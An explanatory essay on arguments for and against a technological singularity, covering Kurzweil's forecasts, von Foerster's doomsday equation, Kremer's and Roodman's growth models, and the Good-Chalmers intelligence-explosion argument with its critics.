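In October 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves argued that faster computers alone would not produce human-level AI, which also needs software. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* sets out their reasoning. People could get the software by understanding the brain in detail, copying brains, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves argued that neuroscience had only begun to explain the brain, so a detailed understanding by 2045 would require science to speed up massively.

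Allen and Greaves expected the opposite, arguing that understanding a natural system gets harder as researchers go deeper. They called this the "complexity brake". Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* quotes their comparison with a bird, whose flight could not be simulated from a complete diagram of its anatomy alone, because the programmer would also need to know how everything works together. Allen and Greaves acknowledged that rare and unexpected insights could release the brake.

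In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen seemed not to have read the 2005 book and had cited only the 2001 essay. In the book, Kurzweil argues that compact designs can produce great abilities. He estimates that the genetic difference between chimpanzees and humans is only a few hundred thousand bytes. But a compact design can still be very hard to understand. For example, nobody could work out how a bird flies from the length of its genome.

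Neither side predicted the route AI would take. In 2001 Kurzweil thought the most compelling way to get the software was to copy the brain's design, and he expected robots the size of blood cells to scan the brain from inside by 2030. Engineers instead trained large neural networks, only loosely modelled on the brain, on enormous amounts of text. The complexity brake may well be real in neuroscience, but it did not hold AI back, because AI researchers did not wait for neuroscientists to understand the brain. Kurzweil had, however, also mentioned trained networks that would learn by reading.

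### From cheaper computing to everything else

The 2001 essay applies the law to "all of technology", while Kurzweil's 2024 book describes it as a law about information technologies, which is much easier to defend. Quiggin illustrated the weakness of the wider claim with his own copy of Kurzweil's 2005 book. It took six weeks to arrive from its American publisher, about as long as it would have taken by steamship in his great-grandfather's time, yet he could download shelves full of other books in minutes. A reader replied that publishing contracts, not technology, had caused the delay. This is a fair correction, and it means that slow change isn't always due to slow invention.

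According to Quiggin, believers in the singularity answer that slow transport won't matter once people can send their minds at the speed of light and assemble goods on the spot from atoms. He found this unconvincing, but he took the spread of cheap computing seriously. If the price of computing falls a thousandfold in twenty years, computers might keep doing much the same things, but faster and almost for free. Their contribution to economic growth would then fade. Alternatively, digital methods could take over one activity after another, and each would start to improve at the pace of computing. This had already happened in communications, where he estimated that technical progress ran at 4 or 5 percent a year for decades and then at about 70 percent a year from around 1990.

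Quiggin argued that computing's share of the economy depends on the elasticity of demand for computing, the percentage increase in use when the price falls by 1 percent. If the elasticity is ε, each halving of the price multiplies total spending on computing by 2^(ε − 1). A thousandfold fall over twenty years is about ten halvings. Leaving aside growth in the rest of the economy, spending would quadruple with an elasticity of 1.2 and fall to a quarter with an elasticity of 0.8. Only a value very close to 1 keeps computing's share steady, which is why he called it a knife-edge. Kurzweil's feedback through money, in which cheaper computing attracts more resources, assumes an elasticity above 1.

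Quiggin republished the review twice in the autumn of 2026. In October, *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026) added the subtitle "Like fusion power, superhuman AI is 20 years away". That claim is hard to defend for mathematics, where AI had already solved one of the most famous open problems. But it doesn't affect his argument about elasticity, which concerns how much people use the technology, not how clever it is. In November, *The singularity and the knife-edge* (Quiggin, 2026) applied the argument to tokens, the fragments of text by which AI companies usually charge. Tokens are becoming much cheaper and demand is growing fast, but Quiggin doubted that demand would grow fast enough to repay the companies building data centres. He thought it a little more plausible that AI would transform some fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave others largely unaffected.

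### The dates

Kurzweil predicts human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045. His reputation as a forecaster lends weight to these dates, but it rests partly on his own assessment of his record. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), in 2010 he judged 86 percent of his earlier predictions correct, though some independent estimates are much lower.

Some of Kurzweil's forecasts about computers have held up well. In 2001 he expected that computers would be able to read on their own by the century's second decade, and that people could then have them read all of the world's literature. Companies now train language models in roughly this way. His forecasts about medicine have been less accurate. In the 2005 book he recalled that James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had expected that within fifty years there would be drugs that let people eat as much as they liked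 without gaining weight. Kurzweil replied that the drugs would be available in five to ten years, but they were not.

Kurzweil's 2029 date for human-level machine intelligence looks good. He notes in his 2024 book that a 2018 survey of AI experts expected it around 2060, but that by May 2022 the consensus on the forecasting site Metaculus matched his date. Progress since then has been very fast. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who contrasts the models of 2023, which could not reliably add four-digit numbers, with the AI that solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours in 2026.

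Whether Kurzweil is right also depends on which of his forecasts people use. One is that a machine will pass the Turing test, meaning that judges who exchange text messages with it and with people cannot tell which is which. He has a bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor on a strict version of this test. Another forecast, which *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes, is that by 2029 an AI will "do everything that any human being can do". That would include fixing a leaking pipe and learning a new job over several months. As of December 2026, the first forecast seems likely to come true on time, while the second is uncertain but no longer eccentric.

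The 2045 date is much harder to assess. Kurzweil used to say that by then people would have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines, and in his 2024 book he says millions of times. He expects this to start in the 2030s, when people connect the outer layers of their brains to computers in the cloud. The lack of any merger so far is no evidence against a date nineteen years away, though Marcus holds it against talk of a singularity. Merging would require safe brain implants that healthy people wanted, so it depends on medicine, where Kurzweil's predicted dates have been less reliable.

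If human-level AI arrives in 2029, Kurzweil will deserve credit for the date, but two steps in his original reasoning will still have been wrong. He estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, from 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second in each connection. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing by about 2023. If his curve was accurate for 2005, the 16-month doubling time since then would move that date to about 2030. He also expected most of the software to come from studying the brain. AI companies made up for the slower fall in prices by spending far more than $1,000 on each model, and they developed the software in other ways.

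Large errors in the inputs to an exponential forecast have little effect on its dates. A twentyfold shortfall in computing per dollar delays the result by only about six years, and Kurzweil pointed out that a much higher or lower estimate of the brain's capacity would move his dates only slightly. A correct date therefore could not show whether the growth rate had been rising, as his law requires, or had stayed the same. A missed date would not refute the law either, because computing could keep getting cheaper on schedule while the software took longer than he expected.

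## The long-run growth of population and output

Kurzweil's milestone plot depends on which events someone chooses. World population is a better test of whether growth has ever sped itself up, because it is one quantity with an obvious unit and a record that goes back thousands of years. In *Doomsday* (*Science*, 1960), von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a curve to two thousand years of that record, and the curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026.

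### The doomsday equation

Heinz von Foerster was a physicist at the University of Illinois who worked in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves. He and two students began with a hypothetical population that faces no shortages. Every member has the same yearly chance of giving birth and the same yearly chance of dying, so the population grows exponentially. Biologists usually assume that crowding slows this growth, producing a logistic S-curve, which fits fruit flies in milk bottles reasonably well.

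Von Foerster and his students argued that people are different because they can talk. People form coalitions, and in the end the whole species acts as a single player in a game against nature. A bigger coalition may play better, so they let the growth rate rise with population. They fitted this rule to 24 estimates, dated from the time of Christ to 1958, and got

N = 179 billion / τ^0.99

where N is world population and τ is the number of years left until 2026.87. The estimates typically lay within about 7 percent of the curve. Because the power is so close to 1, population roughly doubles whenever the time left halves. This is almost exactly the hyperbolic equation with a growth exponent of 2, with people in place of technology.

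The fitted date was uncertain by five and a half years either way, too much to support an exact day. Its decimal does fall in mid-November, and 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. According to the article, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years using the evidence of his time, and Napoleon to within 30. Applied to the past, the formula gives about 200,000 people a million years ago, which is not absurd, but it puts the first human 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

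The actual figures up to 1990 in the table below come from *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993). The last actual figure is a United Nations estimate reported in IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction*.

| Year | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 0.83 billion | 0.90 billion |
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion |
| 2024 | 63 billion | 8.2 billion |

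### How the forecast failed

The formula predicted population well for three decades. According to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), it beat most demographers' projections through the 1970s and 1980s, and population began to fall behind it only around 1993. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, has population still ahead of the formula in 1994, but a one-year difference is well within the error of any world census.

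The growth rate fell below the formula's much earlier than the total population did. It peaked in 1963, three years after the article came out. In the 1960s the formula implied growth of 1.6 percent a year, and population actually grew by 2.0 percent. In the 1980s the formula implied 2.4 percent, but population grew by only 1.8 percent. Population was by then so far above the curve that it stayed there for years after its growth rate had dropped below the formula's. Comparing only the totals would have revealed the change about twenty years late.

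Population growth slowed because people had fewer children as contraception became easier to get, more women went to school and took paid jobs, and more families lived in cities. The world's birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level. Von Foerster and his students had written that our great-great-grandchildren would not starve but "be squeezed to death". They proposed a "peoplo-stat", a social thermostat that would hold population steady by halving the birth rate.

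When the date arrived, people still disagreed about how seriously von Foerster and his coauthors had meant their prediction. MacEachern, in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, cites von Foerster's papers, which show that he wrote a withering reply to one letter about the article before learning that the letter was a joke. Rocha, who had discussed the article with him, recalls in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026) that he meant it as a tongue-in-cheek demonstration that past trends cannot predict a system able to regulate itself, and as a call to act before nature imposed its own limit. Researchers marked the day at a "Doomsday Conference" in Vienna by debating whether warnings of catastrophe help to prevent it (Hindustan Times, *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they're wrong*, 2026).

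The economist Javier Birchenall took the mathematics more seriously in *Science* that October. Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) quotes him as saying that the modelling was sound, but that von Foerster mistook the conditions of his own time for permanent ones. An observer in 200 BCE who extrapolated the trends of early farming would have expected today's population by the year 1000. The doomsday curve also reached today's population too early, though by far less. It reached 8.3 billion in about 2004, and DeGeurin's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026) gives that figure as today's population.

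### More people, more ideas

Von Foerster's coalitions explained only vaguely why a larger population should grow faster. The economist Michael Kremer supplied a mechanism in three steps.

People have ideas, and an idea costs the same to invent however many people use it. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, twice as many people produce twice as many inventions. Kremer therefore made the growth rate of technology, A, proportional to population, p:

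growth rate of A = g × p

Better technology raises output, but land is fixed, so each additional worker adds less than the last. If land's share of output is s, income per person is A/p^s, where A is the level of technology and p is population.

Finally, output feeds more people. Following Thomas Malthus, Kremer assumed that population grows whenever income is above some subsistence level and shrinks whenever it is below. Population therefore settles at the size that brings income back to subsistence. If s is one third, which Kremer considered a generous estimate, a 1 percent improvement in technology eventually supports about 3 percent more people, all as poor as before. Putting the steps together gives

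growth rate of p = (g/s) × p

So the growth rate of population rises in proportion to population itself, which again gives von Foerster's hyperbola. Kremer's figures fit this well for recent centuries. Between 1500 and 1960, population rose about sevenfold and its growth rate rose about eightfold, from 0.25 to 2.0 percent a year.

The most questionable assumption is that each inventor adds a constant percentage to technology, because ideas may get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Kremer considered an extreme case in which each invention adds a fixed amount, however advanced the technology already is. The growth rate of population then rises with roughly the two-thirds power of population, which is slower than under the constant-percentage assumption, but the growth exponent is still about 1.67, well above 1. Ideas getting harder to find would therefore not stop the feedback loop on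 its own, as long as more output keeps producing more people.

The economist Ester Boserup's explanation concerns adoption more than invention. She argued that people take up new methods when crowding forces them to. Kremer replied that, if so, rising incomes should have made people less inventive, but for most of history income and the pace of invention rose together.

Kremer's "population" means everyone whose inventions can reach a place, even after a very long delay. Belgium is richer than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) despite having fewer people, because it has the skills and institutions to use what others invented. Comparing modern countries is therefore a weak test of the theory. For a better one, Kremer needed places that could not borrow one another's inventions at all.

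### The regions that the sea separated

About 12,000 years ago, at the end of the last Ice Age, rising seas began to separate the Old World from the Americas and Australia, and Tasmania and little Flinders Island from the Australian mainland. If more people meant faster invention, the largest region should have been the most advanced by the time Europeans re-established contact, and the smallest should have been the least advanced.

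Around 1500, the world's regions ranked in technology as Kremer expected. In his account, quoted in Athenarium's *The population-technology dynamic*, the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, where the Aztecs and Maya had farming, cities and elaborate calendars. Mainland Australia's people were hunters and gatherers, and Tasmania lacked even some mainland tools, such as the boomerang. Flinders Island has only about 680 square kilometres of land. Collins's *More people, more ideas* quotes Kremer's conclusion that the island's last inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. Kremer suggested that their technology may have gone backwards.

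Five regions would fall into the predicted order by chance only once in 120 tries. But the ranking uses land area to stand for population, and larger regions also offer more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, which could have given the Old World a head start even if the number of inventors made no difference. The two island cases are also more about keeping knowledge than creating it. Discover's *Ten Thousand Years of Solitude* calls Tasmania's isolation the longest known in human history, and a few thousand people with no neighbours can lose a skill when the last person who has it dies.

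### Output since 10,000 BCE

Population is only half of Kremer's loop. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2020) fitted a single model to estimates of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, going back to 10,000 BCE. Earlier hyperbolic models gave one growth rate for each level of output, but Roodman's gives a range of possible rates whose centre shifts as output rises. It treats wars, plagues and unusually good centuries as random shocks around a trend. He estimated from the data how strongly growth depends on output, then ran the model forward from 2019.

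In the fitted model, an explosion to infinity is "essentially inevitable", with a median date of 2047. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, a critique by one of his colleagues, restates this as a 50 percent chance that the world economy will be growing by at least 30 percent a year by 2043. At that rate, output doubles in under three years.

Roodman called the 2047 result implausible, though he did not think this alone invalidated the method. He noted that the model reproduces the steady growth of recent decades poorly, and that a model tracking several quantities at once might do better. When he let natural resources change along with output, the model no longer produced infinities, and explosive growth could turn into collapse. In a July 2020 draft, Roodman concluded that the model's good fit to the past suggests that the human system is unstable more than that it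 is destined to ascend.

The model also fits the historical figures a little too closely. Most of them fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the distribution it implies, but only a fifth would if the model were well calibrated. Either the model allows for larger shocks than actually occurred, or the ancient figures are smoother than the true history. The second is easy to believe, given how scholars produced those figures.

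### One curve or several jumps

Nobody recorded the world's output in 5000 BCE, so the economic historian Brad De Long had to estimate it (Hanson, 2000). He found that between about 1850 and 1950, world population growth rose linearly with income per person. He assumed that the same relationship held in earlier times and used it to estimate ancient incomes from ancient population growth. The ancient output figures in his series are therefore derived mostly from population, so a curve that fits one will tend to fit the other.

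The population figures are hardly more reliable. In 1833 a newspaper owner in Tasmania, Henry Melville, put the island's population before colonisation at 20,000. Jorgen Jorgenson, who had led one of the armed parties that hunted the island's people, put it at 2,000 to 3,000. Contemporaries disagreed this much about one island, so estimates for the whole world in the Stone Age deserve very little trust. Even for the year 1, von Foerster's curve gives 95 million people and Kremer's table gives 170 million. The curve closely fitted von Foerster's own estimates, so the two sets of estimates must differ widely.

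The data are loose enough to fit shapes other than a smooth hyperbola. Hanson used De Long's figures to describe history as a sequence of separate exponential modes (hunting, farming and industry), each much faster than the one before. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who commented on Roodman's paper, has argued that the evidence for one continuously accelerating curve is weak, and that the Industrial Revolution may have been a distinct change of pace.

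Kremer's own table supports this reading more than his theory would lead one to expect. Population grew from 7 million in 4000 BCE to 220 million in 800 CE, so if the growth rate were proportional to population, it should have risen about thirtyfold. Instead it fluctuated around an average of about 0.07 percent a year, a doubling roughly every 970 years, with no upward trend. Before 5000 BCE the rate had been about a fifteenth of that. Farming therefore appears to have raised the growth rate sharply, after which the rate stayed roughly level for thousands of years.

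The industrial period looks different, closer to sustained acceleration than to a single jump. Kremer's population growth rates rise from 0.25 percent in the sixteenth century to 0.45 percent in the later eighteenth, 0.8 percent around 1900 and 2.0 percent in the 1960s, with interruptions such as the Thirty Years' War. Yakovenko's *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions* finds a similar pattern in data running to 2023. Population at first grew exponentially, doubling about every 2,000 years, then gradually sped up and became hyperbolic only around 1700, on a curve that would reach infinity in 2030. Naudé's *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered* (2026) also arrives at about 1700, using a model in which six very unlikely steps must occur in turn before growth can take off.

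The choice between these readings matters most for forecasting. If one hyperbola runs through all of history, extending it gives a date, as in Roodman's model. If growth comes in jumps, large changes of pace are possible, but the record is of very little help in predicting the next one. The readings differ little for the three centuries before 1960, because the acceleration then was too large to blame on bad data.

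### The missing children

In Kremer's simple loop, every improvement in technology leads to a larger population, and incomes do not rise. In a more realistic version, population takes time to respond, so technology can grow faster than population and income per person slowly rises. Kremer also assumed that beyond a certain income, people have fewer children as they get richer. As in the actual record, the model then produces thousands of years of accelerating population growth, followed by a slowdown once the loop has raised incomes enough to lower birth rates.

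Inventions still raise output, but in rich countries extra output no longer produces extra people. The colleague's critique of Roodman uses this to explain why growth has not increased since 1880. If ideas get harder to find, the number of researchers must grow exponentially just to keep technology growing at a steady exponential rate. For growth to accelerate, the number of researchers must grow even faster, which happened only while higher output led to faster population growth. Ord notes that in the economist Charles Jones's version of the model, technology cannot sustain even exponential growth if the population is fixed.

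In *1960*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2019) writes that the singularity "was cancelled" that year. The phrase fits population better than output, because incomes kept rising while the birth rate fell. The United Nations expects world population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. If Kremer was right that the number of inventors is proportional to population, it should level off too, unless a larger share of people take up research or, as Alexander suggests, money can buy researchers in the form of AI.

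## The argument that smarter machines would build smarter machines

In Michael Kremer's model, inventions made it possible to feed more people, and more people produced more inventions, until families grew richer and chose to have fewer children. I. J. Good's intelligence explosion is a similar loop with machines in place of people. Falling birth rates cannot interrupt it, because anyone who owns a machine that can do research can pay to run more copies of it. Whether the loop speeds up depends on how much each machine improves on the one that designed it.

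### Good's argument and Vinge's version

In 1965, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and he thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first such machine before the end of the twentieth century.

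The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, fills in a step that Good left out. If people build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines, it can design a better machine than any they could. Since people designed this machine, it can design one better than itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor, provided that a more intelligent machine is also a better designer. But the argument doesn't establish how much better each machine will be than the last, and most of the later disagreement is about that.

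Vernor Vinge's 1993 version describes four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers, networks, links between people and computers, and better brains. Having several routes made him more confident that the loop would start, since another might succeed if one failed. He also thought that amplifying human intelligence would probably be much easier than building an AI from nothing, because people already have solutions to the hardest problems in their heads.

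Vinge also argued that the loop would be fast. Animals can adapt and invent, but often no faster than natural selection works. People can imagine the result of an action without trying it, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection. He expected machines that could run such imagined trials much faster to make an equally large difference.

Vinge did not think that speed alone was enough. He called a mind like ours that only ran much faster "weakly superhuman", and doubted that a thousand years of a dog's thinking, run at high speed, would add up to any human insight. Chalmers also distinguishes a speed explosion from an intelligence explosion, though he notes that they work well together. If each machine took two years of its own working time to build a successor twice as fast and 10 percent more intelligent, both speed and intelligence would pass every finite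 level within four calendar years.

### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument then has three premises:

1. Before long, there will be AI.
2. If there is AI, there will soon be AI+.
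3. If there is AI+, there will soon be AI++.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon" means within decades, a much slower timetable than in most discussions of a singularity. Each premise also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a shortage of energy or a decision not to continue. Chalmers does not count everything that might prevent a singularity as a defeater, because that would make the conclusion true by definition.

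Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine, which people will eventually be able to simulate closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to do it faster. Some philosophers object that a simulated brain might have no consciousness or real understanding. Chalmers sets this objection aside by measuring intelligence entirely by behaviour, because a machine that acted superintelligently would transform the world even if it had neither.

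In 2010 he put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half, and said he would be surprised to see it within three decades. Those estimates now look cautious. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) says governments should take seriously the possibility that AI will do all AI research within a few years.

The second premise depends on how people build AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Having children reliably creates human-level intelligence, but it isn't extendible, because doing it better doesn't produce geniuses. Simulating a brain more and more exactly isn't extendible either. Machine learning probably is extendible, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Since AI companies use machine learning, the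 premise looks more plausible than it did in 2010. It would still fail if human intelligence were at or near the upper limit, but Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently reached that limit.

The third premise contains Good's loop. Chalmers calls the first AI+ "AI₁" and its creator "AI₀", and δ is the ratio of AI₁'s intelligence to AI₀'s. He claims that every machine in the series can build a successor at least δ times as intelligent as itself. This follows from his "proportionality thesis" that if one machine is more intelligent than another by some factor, it is also better at designing intelligent machines by at least that factor. If δ is 1.1 and AI++ means a hundred times human intelligence, the series reaches AI++ in 49 generations, since 1.1⁴⁹ is about 107.

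The thesis only has to hold for one kind of system that people can build, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach AI++. A system less intelligent than humans could also start the loop if it were good enough at improving itself. Even so, Chalmers regards the thesis as his most crucial assumption. In his 2012 reply to 26 commentaries on the article, he expressed "mild disappointment" that none had concentrated on it.

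Chalmers considers motives the most likely defeaters. People might not want to build AI+, or might prevent others from building it, and an AI+ might decide that creating successors was not in its interest. Vinge thought prevention hopeless because automation brings such large economic and military advantages that a ban only ensures that someone else gets there first. When Chalmers discussed the question at the West Point military academy, the consensus was also that the American government would not block such research, for fear that a foreign power would succeed first. He still left open the possibility of prevention. Chan and colleagues urge governments to develop ways to constrain an intelligence explosion, which would be defeaters in Chalmers's sense if they worked.

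### One scale of intelligence

The argument assumes that intelligence is a single quantity that can be compared across humans, machines and mice. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who heard Chalmers present the argument in a talk, complained on the website of IEET, a technology-ethics institute, that Chalmers refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++. The published article defines them, but only by comparison with human intelligence, which it leaves undefined.

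Chalmers says the argument works without the word "intelligence". It needs some ability that is self-amplifying, meaning that a system with more of it is proportionately better at creating systems with that ability. Programming might be one. This ability must also correlate with others that people care about, such as the ability to do science. If both conditions hold and nothing intervenes, those other abilities grow explosively along with the first.

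The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, is the most thorough critic of the argument, yet he accepts this answer. In the Into AI Safety interview *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, he suggested combining a hundred intelligence tests and reasoning benchmarks into one score. If machines' scores rose at an accelerating rate to far above the human level, he said, it would not be very reassuring to be told that this wasn't really intelligence.

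Even if the argument avoids the word "intelligence", it is still unclear which abilities go together. Chalmers calls this a substantive open question, but suspects that enough abilities go together to make an explosion interesting. Chan and colleagues suggest that AI could become superhuman in narrow fields such as mathematics long before it did so generally. If machines improved their successors through programming skill alone, they could produce extraordinary programmers that were no better at diplomacy or medicine than earlier machines.

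Greater intelligence may not bring a much greater ability to design intelligence, either. The computer scientist Toby Walsh raised several objections to the argument in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). The one he thought strongest, quoted in Roman Yampolskiy's reply, *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), is that believers in the singularity confuse the intelligence to do a task with the ability to improve that intelligence. A brilliant chess player, for example, may have no idea how to train another.

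Chalmers defended the link with the example of Alan Turing, the mathematician who helped to found computer science. He suggested that Turing was only a little better at design than an average person, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designs nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but far worse at designing machines, so the example concerns design ability rather than intelligence. He also points out that the difference in design ability may not have been small, and that Turing's machines could not design anything.

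The example also comes from the start of computing, when nobody had yet made the easy discoveries, so its large gain cannot show that gains will stay large after dozens of generations.

### Gains that shrink

Chalmers thought diminishing returns might be the most serious obstacle to a self-amplifying ability. He imagined a 10 percent increase in intelligence leading to a 5 percent increase in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. The table compares this with gains that stay at 10 percent and with gains that shrink more slowly (10 percent divided by the generation number). All three series start at a score of 100.

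| Generation | Every gain is 10% | Gains of 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%… | Gains of 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25%… |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 121 | 115.5 | 115.5 |
| 3 | 133.1 | 119.4 | 118.4 |
| 10 | 259 | 133 | 121.3 |
| 100 | 1,378,000 | 167 | 121.4 |

When each gain is half the last, the score never passes about 121.4, even though every machine builds a better one. Walsh gives another example of halving gains, in which the system never more than doubles its intelligence. The score in the middle column has no ceiling, but it would take about 6 × 10¹⁹ generations to reach a hundred times the starting level. At one generation a second, that is more than a hundred times the age of the universe.

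Good's reasoning establishes only that each machine can design a better one. This is consistent with every column, so his "unquestionably" does not follow. Chalmers's version is valid because the proportionality thesis rules out the two columns in which the gains shrink. If every machine can build a successor at least δ times as intelligent, where δ is a fixed number above 1, and the machines keep building, they will eventually pass any given level of intelligence. The induction is over generations rather than years, so it would imply growth without limit in a finite time only if the generation time kept shrinking as Ord requires.

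How fast the gains shrink also depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. Chalmers concedes that if the argument works for one measure, it will almost certainly fail for a rescaled one, such as its logarithm. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, the steady 10 percent gains in the table become 2.00, 2.04, 2.08 and so on, and the percentage increases shrink. Rescaling can also have the opposite effect. In the column with a ceiling of 121.4, the distance to the ceiling roughly halves in each generation, so a measure defined as one divided by that distance roughly doubles each time and grows without limit.

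Neither rescaling changes the machines. The thesis is meaningful only if its scale measures something outside the test, such as how much research a machine can do in a month.

### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that machines may reach roughly human intelligence, but he doubts that their intelligence would then keep growing exponentially or hyperbolically over several orders of magnitude. He argues that the claim of such growth is extraordinary and so needs extraordinary evidence, and he finds the evidence thin.

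He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish in the shallows are caught first and the ones left are shrewder and live deeper. Many fields have needed more and more research to make the same progress, and he sees no reason for AI research to be different. He says using machines as researchers doesn't help, because the difficulty comes from the problem itself, whoever is working on it. Yampolskiy defended the singularity against Walsh, but he also expected improvements to become rarer and smaller after an early phase of easy gains.

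Research can also stall at a bottleneck. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the remaining tenth stays as slow as before, the whole process is only ten times faster. The slow part may include physical work, such as mining materials and building factories. Physics also imposes limits, since transistors are already close to the size of atoms. Both points are strong arguments against infinite growth. They are weaker arguments against Chalmers's AI++, which needs only a hundredfold increase, because nobody knows where the limits of intelligence lie.

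Thorstad then argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, a factor of 33 million, but few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a study which found that computing power grew exponentially while performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the modelling of oil reservoirs improved only linearly.

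Thorstad's argument depends partly on the scale used to measure progress. Chess and Go programs have Elo ratings, and a 400-point advantage means odds of about ten to one, whatever the players' ratings. If a program gains 400 points every few years, its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially, even though its rating rises in a straight line. This objection doesn't apply to weather forecasting, which is measured in ordinary units, such as the error in a predicted temperature. Genewein and colleagues think that continued exponential growth in computing could bring linear or exponential growth in AI's abilities, or anything in between.

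Thorstad's other main target is Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines the speed of improvement as the effort put into improving a system divided by its "recalcitrance", the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. Suppose the system does the work itself and its effort is proportional to its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance is inversely proportional to intelligence, growth is hyperbolic, with speed proportional to the square of intelligence. Sebastian Benthall's *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) works out a case Bostrom did not mention, in which recalcitrance rises with intelligence. Growth then approaches a straight line, and there is no explosion.

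Bostrom drew his evidence for falling recalcitrance from Moore's law. If computers doubled in capacity every 18 months while research effort stayed constant, each unit of effort must have produced more and more capacity. Under that assumption, a system's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad answers that effort was far from constant, because doubling the number of transistors on a chip took about eighteen times as much research in 2014 as in 1971.

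That correction weakens Bostrom's argument less than Thorstad supposes. The eighteenfold increase is in the effort per doubling, whereas recalcitrance is the effort per unit, and each doubling adds twice as many transistors as the one before. A doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplies the count about three million times, so the effort needed to add one more transistor fell by a factor of about 165,000. In Bostrom's equation, this lowers the growth exponent from 2 to about 1.8, which still gives a mathematical singularity. Thorstad's objection that transistors are not intelligence is stronger, because it means Bostrom's history of chips provides little evidence about how hard it is to improve minds.

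### The replies

A reader commenting on *Summary*, an online digest of Thorstad's paper, accepted that improvements get harder to find but pointed out that AI's research output could grow faster than the difficulty of improving AI. Suppose each doubling of AI's ability takes 50 percent more research than the last, but also doubles the amount of research that AI can do in a year. If the first doubling takes a year, the second takes nine months, the third takes less than seven, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. If each doubling instead needs three times as much research as the last, the first three take 1 year, 1½ years and 2¼ years, and progress slows down.

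Diminishing returns therefore do not refute the argument by themselves, even when they compound over many generations, as Thorstad stresses. The outcome depends on whether the difficulty of research rises faster than its supply. The reply also avoids the problem of defining intelligence, because it measures AI by the research it does. As the reader admitted, it does not show that machines would become orders of magnitude smarter than people, only that they might do orders of magnitude more intellectual work.

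Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025), in *Rebooting the Singularity*, answer the recent critics at greater length. They develop a mathematical model of when strong growth would occur and cite evidence that progress in machine learning could meet its conditions. By default, the model assumes that doubling effective computing power (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) doubles the number of AI systems doing research. A critic objected in an online exchange that running two AI systems is not like hiring two people, because the systems are identical copies, while each new person brings different ideas and training.

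Kirk-Giannini replied with a thought experiment about Ava, a talented researcher at a leading laboratory. Talent is limited, so a laboratory that hires more engineers has to settle for weaker and weaker candidates. If it could copy Ava instead, every new hire would be as good as she is, and the copies could retrain and develop new ideas as people do. The critic agreed about the first few copies, but thought that a company staffed only by Avas would share all her blind spots.

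Both of them have a point. A thousand copies of Ava could easily run a thousand separate experiments, but if Ava were wrong about what was worth testing, nobody in the building would correct the mistake. The thought experiment can't show how quickly the value of extra copies falls, because that depends on how research works.

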